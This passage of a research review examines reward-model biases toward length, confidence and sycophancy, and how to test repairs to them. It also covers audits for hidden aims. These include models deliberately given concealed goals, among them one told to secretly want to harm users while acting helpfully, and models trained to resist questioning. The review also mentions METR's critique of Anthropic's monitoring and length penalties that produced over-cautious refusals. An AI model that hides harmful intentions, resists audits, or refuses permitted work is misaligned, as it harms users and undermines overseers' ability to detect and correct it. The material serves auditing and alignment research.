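The second method compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each next word and exaggerates the differences. Suppose training raised the probability of a revealing word from 0.01% to 1%. The word would still appear in only one in a hundred ordinary samples, but its probability would have grown a hundredfold, so it would stand out in the comparison. This method can also work without the earlier version, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

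The weight comparison did substantially better than earlier methods on models that learned from documents but no better than the baseline on those that learned from examples. The same was true of most AuditBench tools. This is discouraging for detecting verbosity, because chat models mostly learn their style from examples and rewards. A full RLHF run also changes many things at once, so there is little reason to expect one tendency to dominate the strongest pattern.

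Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, uses the earlier version as a judge of the later one's answers. Amram told a small chat model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpfully. It then gave ordinary advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about too much change from a cashier, and filters removed anything suspicious. Amram next gave each answer x to the model as it was after pretraining alone, beneath one of two descriptions. Description A introduced an assistant that secretly wants to do harm, and description B an ordinary one. The evidence for A over B is

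$$\Lambda(x) = \ln P(x \mid A) - \ln P(x \mid B)$$

A value of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as probable under description A. One answer is usually weak evidence, so Amram adds up the values for 30 answers. In random pairs of these sets, one from the secretly harmful model and one from the ordinary model, the harmful model's set had the higher total 94% of the time. GPT-4.1, asked directly which assistant had written each answer, scored 48%, no better than guessing.

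This method could test for an aim to impress. One description would say that the assistant wants readers to think it clever, and the other that it just tends to write at length. But the auditor has to supply both descriptions, so the method can only compare explanations the auditor already suspects. Amram also created the intention with an instruction, and an aim that developed during training may leave different traces.

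### From planted tendencies to natural ones

Almost all the evidence that audits work comes from tests on models with deliberately planted tendencies. This makes auditing look easier than it is, because the auditors know there is something to find and can tell when they have found it. The planted behaviours are also narrow, and were added by fine-tuning in a short, separate stage at the end of training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that such fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A tendency that builds up over a whole training run may not leave such a signature.

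In another respect, planted tendencies are harder to find, because the researchers trained these models to resist questions. Nobody is known to have trained a chat model to deny that it writes too much. RLHF could still discourage awkward admissions, which is the premise of one of the 52 invented errors. But a naturally verbose model probably has no explanation to hide, so an auditor may learn more by examining its rewards than by questioning it, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

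*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by training between 3 and 25% of a model's parameters on it. Models that already had a hidden tendency toward the behaviour then show it more than models that didn't. Training too many parameters removes the difference, presumably because any model can learn the behaviour if the training is strong enough. The method separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, and the paper also applies it to hidden behaviours that arose naturally in open-weight models. The auditor must again suspect a specific behaviour first, so the method is more useful late in a search than early.

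A simple calculation shows how little an auditor learns from finding nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the audit would find it 35.5% of the time, as AuditBench's investigator does with chat alone, and would never raise a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is still

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.645}{0.1 \times 0.645 + 0.9} \approx 6.7\%$$

With the best tool's 58% it would be 4.5%, and with the 22.2% from the hardest group it would be 8%. Repeating the audit helps less than expected because an investigator tends to miss the same things each time. Using only chat, AuditBench's investigator found the model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but its deference to users in only 17.

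### How much assurance a developer can give

Developers already rely on such methods when they judge whether their own models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models and on the training and alignment assessment of the current ones. It also cites experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, but treats them as evidence only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

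Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

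Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test any models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but according to METR it did neither, and Anthropic's comments did not change any conclusions. A company's right to veto a review would normally be a reason to suspect that the review was too kind, so it does not weaken a verdict this critical.

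An aim to impress readers is much milder than the catastrophic harm the review is about. It would be easier to study in one way, since it could affect millions of ordinary answers, while sabotage might happen only once. But auditors could also overlook it more easily, because each answer would seem only slightly long or overconfident. An auditor who finds no hidden aim in a verbose model should therefore report which techniques they used and how often those techniques find planted aims in similar models. Otherwise, the result is weak evidence that the verbosity is only a habit.

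## How to remove an incentive and check that it has not moved

A developer can try to fix a verbose model without knowing whether its verbosity is a habit or an aim. Removing the suspected incentive also tests whether it contributes to the verbosity. If the developer retrains the same base policy without the incentive and the answers get shorter, the incentive was probably helping to make them long. If the answers stay long, the cause may be the fine-tuning examples or the training algorithm, or the developer may have removed only part of the incentive.

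Length penalties such as GR3 are a poor test of removing an incentive, because they add an opposite incentive and leave the original one in place. Retraining should also start from the base policy, because a trained model already writes long answers, and a reward that doesn't depend on length will do little to shorten them.

A repair can also weaken training as a whole. Scores often vary less once length stops affecting them, which reduces the optimisation pressure. Answers might then shorten only because the policy has moved less from its starting point. To rule this out, Lamparth and colleagues recommend rescaling the repaired scores to their original spread. (GRPO already does something similar when it divides by the spread of rewards in each group.)

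### Penalties, balanced data and separate scores

The easiest repair is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token. This needs no new data or reward model, but it penalises useful facts as much as padding. R-DPO, a 2024 method, adds such a penalty to direct preference optimisation. In one setting, GPT-4 preferred the penalised model's summaries to those in the dataset about 45% of the time, compared with 56% for the model without a penalty. R-DPO's developers called this drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. GR3 reduces the harm to quality by multiplying the reward by a length-based factor instead of subtracting a penalty.

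Balancing the preference data can also hurt performance. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data, their reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Bu and colleagues later trained a policy on a reward model built from balanced data. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before RLHF, so balancing had evidently done more than cancel the growth in length. In comparisons with the ordinary RLHF policy, GPT-4o preferred the new policy's answers 25% of the time and the ordinary policy's answers 45% of the time.

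ODIN, another method from 2024, trains a reward model to produce two scores whose sum predicts raters' choices. Training pushes one score to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the other. In the ODIN experiments, the remaining score had almost no correlation with length and largely kept its accuracy. The resulting policies also did better than ordinary RLHF policies whose answers were the same length.

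Later attempts to reproduce ODIN were less successful. Bu and colleagues found no advantage over ordinary RLHF, though they compared policies after the same number of training steps instead of at equal length. In another comparison, ODIN's corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 12.2%, against 19.0% for ordinary RLHF. But the policy had started at 17.0%, so the ODIN run may have failed. Bu and colleagues did better with a variant that keeps the length score and learns how much to weight it for each prompt. GPT-4o preferred the variant's answers 37% of the time and the ordinary policy's 28% of the time, and the variant's answers were about 13% shorter. This supports the suspicion that discarding length entirely loses some useful information.

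### Edits to the reward model's internal features

Earlier repairs showed that counterexamples and the removal of a single direction can each reduce a reward model's biases. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to edit finer-grained features without retraining the reward model. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text. They then looked for autoencoder features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version, and switched off the top ten whenever the reward model scored an answer.

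Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the Hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Most of the features were in the first few layers of the network, which makes sense for something as superficial as Markdown. The method requires an autoencoder that fits the reward model, and Sun and colleagues used ones built for the underlying Llama model. Those autoencoders became unreliable after the first ten layers, so the method might work less well for a trait such as misplaced confidence, which is less visible in the text's surface style.

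Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last step of the reward model, which multiplies its internal activity h by a list of weights w to produce the score. For each feature, such as length or confidence, they find the direction C in which h tends to move as the feature increases. They then change the weights:

$$w' = w - s\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

With s = 1, movement along C no longer affects the score. For a single direction, this is the same calculation as Fein and colleagues' repair, which changed h, not w. The method is new in how it chooses edits. It sets each s so that accuracy on held-out preferences falls by no more than a fixed amount. Given a new set of answers, it picks the features that seem to influence the scores most, without needing to know which answers people preferred.

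Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard questions, 6.9 on a benchmark of judges' biases, and 18.0 on a set of Arena votes where style conflicts with people's choices. The repair raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on the Arena set from 20% to 56%, which is a large gain but still only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Tests like these can make a repair look better than it is. If the better answer always has the plainer style, a reward model that has learned to penalize elaborate style will also score well. Sun and colleagues report that overall performance held up, which is some reassurance. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence because they trained policies, using the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the answers. The edited reward reduced unnecessary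 verbosity and sycophancy, while judged quality stayed about the same. This is the removal test, and its result supports the diagnosis that the original reward encouraged both traits. Claude did not judge misplaced confidence.

### When shorter answers became less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a repair to one feature shifts optimisation pressure onto another. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. To test confidence, they asked the trained models 1,000 trivia questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals:

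| | Before RLHF | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Trivia questions correct | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 25 points | 24 points | 30 points | 43 points |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% (71–74) | 71% (67–74) | 65% (62–69) |
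| Multiple-choice questions correct | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

In the control runs, which had no penalty (λ = 0), RLHF left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the harm. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

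The evidence that the policy learned to sound confident is weaker. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points as λ rose from 0 to 8, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues argue from earlier studies of reward models that the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, but they didn't test this on their policies' answers. They also didn't measure whether the penalty led to more refusals.

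The harm was also clear only with λ = 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than they were before RLHF. With λ = 4, answers returned to about their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, although four runs can't rule out a modest effect. The researchers had limited answers to 256 tokens during training, so there was little verbosity to remove. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding brevity can make a model less reliable, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of only removing a preference for length.

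There is some sign of the same problem in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which applied a similar penalty to three larger models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, GPT-4's preference for the penalised models' answers still declined late in training, and the models became prone to over-cautious refusals. The paper gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

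### How a repair to one feature moves another

A repair can change a feature without changing the reward for it. Suppose a reward model scores answers by length L, confidence C and correctness Q:

$$r = aL + bC + wQ$$

Measure each feature in standard deviations from the base policy's average. Let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence in the base policy's answers, and τ the correlation between length and correctness. Confidence and correctness are uncorrelated. If the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, the covariance formula gives exact averages for the trained policy:

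$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \beta\,(b + \rho a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q] = \beta\,(w + \tau a)$$

Removing the reward for length sets a to zero, so average confidence changes by −βρa and average correctness by −βτa. If longer answers tend to be less confident, ρ is negative and confidence rises, because the reward for length had been lowering it.

In this invented example, β = 2, b = 0.3, w = 0.4, ρ = −0.4 and τ = 0.2:

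| Reward for length | Average length | Average confidence | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (a = 0.5) | +0.92 | +0.20 | +1.00 |
| Removed (a = 0) | −0.08 | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| Replaced by a penalty (a = −0.5) | −1.08 | +1.00 | +0.60 |

The penalty makes answers shorter, more confident and less correct, as in the Llama experiment. But the explanation depends on the correlations in a model's own answers, which Lamparth and colleagues did not measure for that policy. A negative ρ is plausible, because other research has found that models write more when unsure.

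The same calculation suggests that a length penalty could make a model more sycophantic by favouring answers that endorse the user's behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts. In the Llama experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model gave in when challenged. Giving in is a different kind of sycophancy from endorsement, so neither result settles whether a length penalty makes models more sycophantic.

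### The possible outcomes of a repair

To define a repair precisely, Lamparth and colleagues use linear reliance, which is the weight each feature gets when a regression predicts the reward from all the features together. If Φ is the list of features, the weights are

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

where the averages run over a test set. In the example above, the weights are just a, b and w. Linear reliance resembles Δ, the gap in reward between equally good answers, but it holds quality fixed only if the list of features includes a measure of quality.

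The standard way to remove a length incentive is to subtract the length weight times the response's length from every score. On the test set, the new reward's reliance on length is then exactly zero, and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. The algebra guarantees both results, so checking them on the same test set is no evidence that the repair works.

What matters is how the trained policy changes. Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the repaired reward with one trained on the original, and classify the result by its true quality and by any spurious features that the repair did not target:

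| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A developer can distinguish two possible causes of overcorrection by repeating the repair at partial strengths. If removing half of the reward for length improves quality over the original, the full repair removed too much of it. If no partial repair helps, length was probably a useful sign of quality. The outcome can also depend on the test set used to estimate the weights, for instance on whether people or AI judges labelled it.

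These labels can be misleading about the reward. If b is zero in the invented example, the original reward favours only length and correctness. Removing length then leaves a reward for correctness alone, which is what the developer wants. Yet average confidence rises from −0.4 to 0, its level in the base policy, and average correctness falls from 1.0 to 0.8, so the repair counts as harmful substitution in the table. Correctness falls because the reward for length had favoured longer answers, which were more often correct. Raising β from 2 to 2.5 would restore correctness to 1.0 and leave confidence at the base policy's level. A developer who sees a bad label should therefore try more optimisation pressure before giving up on the repaired reward.

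### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed test set can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection. The proof takes four steps:

1. Fix a set of test answers. For each one, record its original score, its repaired score, its features and even its true quality, which real benchmarks can't know.
2. Any benchmark on this set calculates its result from those records, so identical records always give identical results.
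3. Choose four base policies that differ in how length correlates with confidence and correctness. The records contain nothing about these policies.
4. Train each base policy on the original reward and on the repaired one, and compare the two results.

The proof uses the reward L + C + Q, and the repair removes L. At β = 1, the four base policies could give these results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
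|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark gives the same result in all four rows. Adding more test questions or more features doesn't help, because the missing information is about the base policy.

The proof shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. Test scores can still be useful predictors. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) compared ten reward models and found that accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. These correlations are fairly strong, but a developer who relied on test scores to choose a reward model would sometimes choose badly.

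The developer can also get around the proof if the test answers come from the base policy and β is known. They can weight each answer by e^{βr}, as in the covariance formula, to estimate the trained policy's averages without training it. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the base policy rarely writes, since the sample will contain few of them.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring quality and the other features in both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. The hard part in practice is measuring true quality and thinking of all the features that might change.

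### What published repairs have shown

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to show a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out that the bias had moved to one of them. The other thirteen either did not measure how the repair affected the policy's quality or did not separate that effect from the effects of other changes. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

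This standard is strict, and many of the twelve repairs may well have succeeded without meeting it. BiasReducer, which is not in the survey, comes closer to meeting it than most because it measured verbosity, sycophancy and quality in trained policies.

In the retests, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers by a small Llama model. Removing a direction for verbosity, as Fein and colleagues did, improved the chosen answers on AlpacaEval for four of five reward models, with win rates of 51.5 to 54.4% against the unrepaired version. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the win rate was 46.2%. The correction by Huang and colleagues, which adjusts scores according to length, won significantly more often than the unrepaired version for two reward models and significantly less often for two others. On school maths, this correction lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices from 71.5%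 to 67.9%. Fein and Lamparth worked on both the direction-removal method and these retests, so the comparison between the two methods is not independent. The mixed results for both methods still suggest that a repair that works with one reward model needs testing again on the next.

### A length penalty with better side effects

Penalising length can also make a model's written reasoning more faithful. One experiment trained small reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B, on maths problems with a length penalty. When a hint changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, the penalty made its reasoning more likely to give the hint as grounds for the answer. Shorter reasoning tends to be more faithful anyway, but that accounted for less than half of the improvement under the strongest penalty.

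This doesn't contradict the Llama experiment, because the two setups were very different. The maths training rewarded only correct answers and gave longer ones less reward, so a wrong answer scored zero however short it was. In the Llama experiment, a reward model scored the answers, and a short wrong answer could beat a longer correct one. The maths penalty also applied mainly to reasoning rather than to a chat answer, and the model improved at admitting that it had used hints, not at factual accuracy or calibration.

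The penalty on reasoning also lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy at counting spelling mistakes. On a long text that contained one mistake, accuracy fell from 94% to 84%, partly because the model sometimes checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. Repeating the Llama experiment with a penalty that applied only to correct answers would show how much of the harm came from rewarding brevity in wrong answers.

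### A checklist for testing a repair

A developer who wants to remove an incentive for verbosity could test the repair as follows:

1. Train the same base policy on the original reward and on the repaired one, with several random seeds for each. If training is too expensive, use both rewards to select the best of many answers from the base policy.
2. Keep the optimisation pressure comparable by matching the spread of the scores, and try several strengths of repair, including zero.
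3. Measure the length of the policies' own answers against what each question needs, and check that the repair has not made them shorter than that.
4. Compare stated confidence with accuracy on the same questions.
5. Count how often each policy endorses a user's mistake or abandons a correct answer when challenged.
6. Measure correctness on open questions as well as multiple-choice ones, and count refusals separately.
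7. Repeat the test with a different base policy, since the same repaired reward can have different effects on it.

This is affordable for a small model. Lamparth and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single rented GPU or through an online service. The checks are still necessary when several features are repaired at once, because the incentive can move to a feature that wasn't repaired. Reading a sample of answers from both policies, without knowing which is which, may reveal a change that nobody thought to measure, such as more formatting or a new verbal tic.
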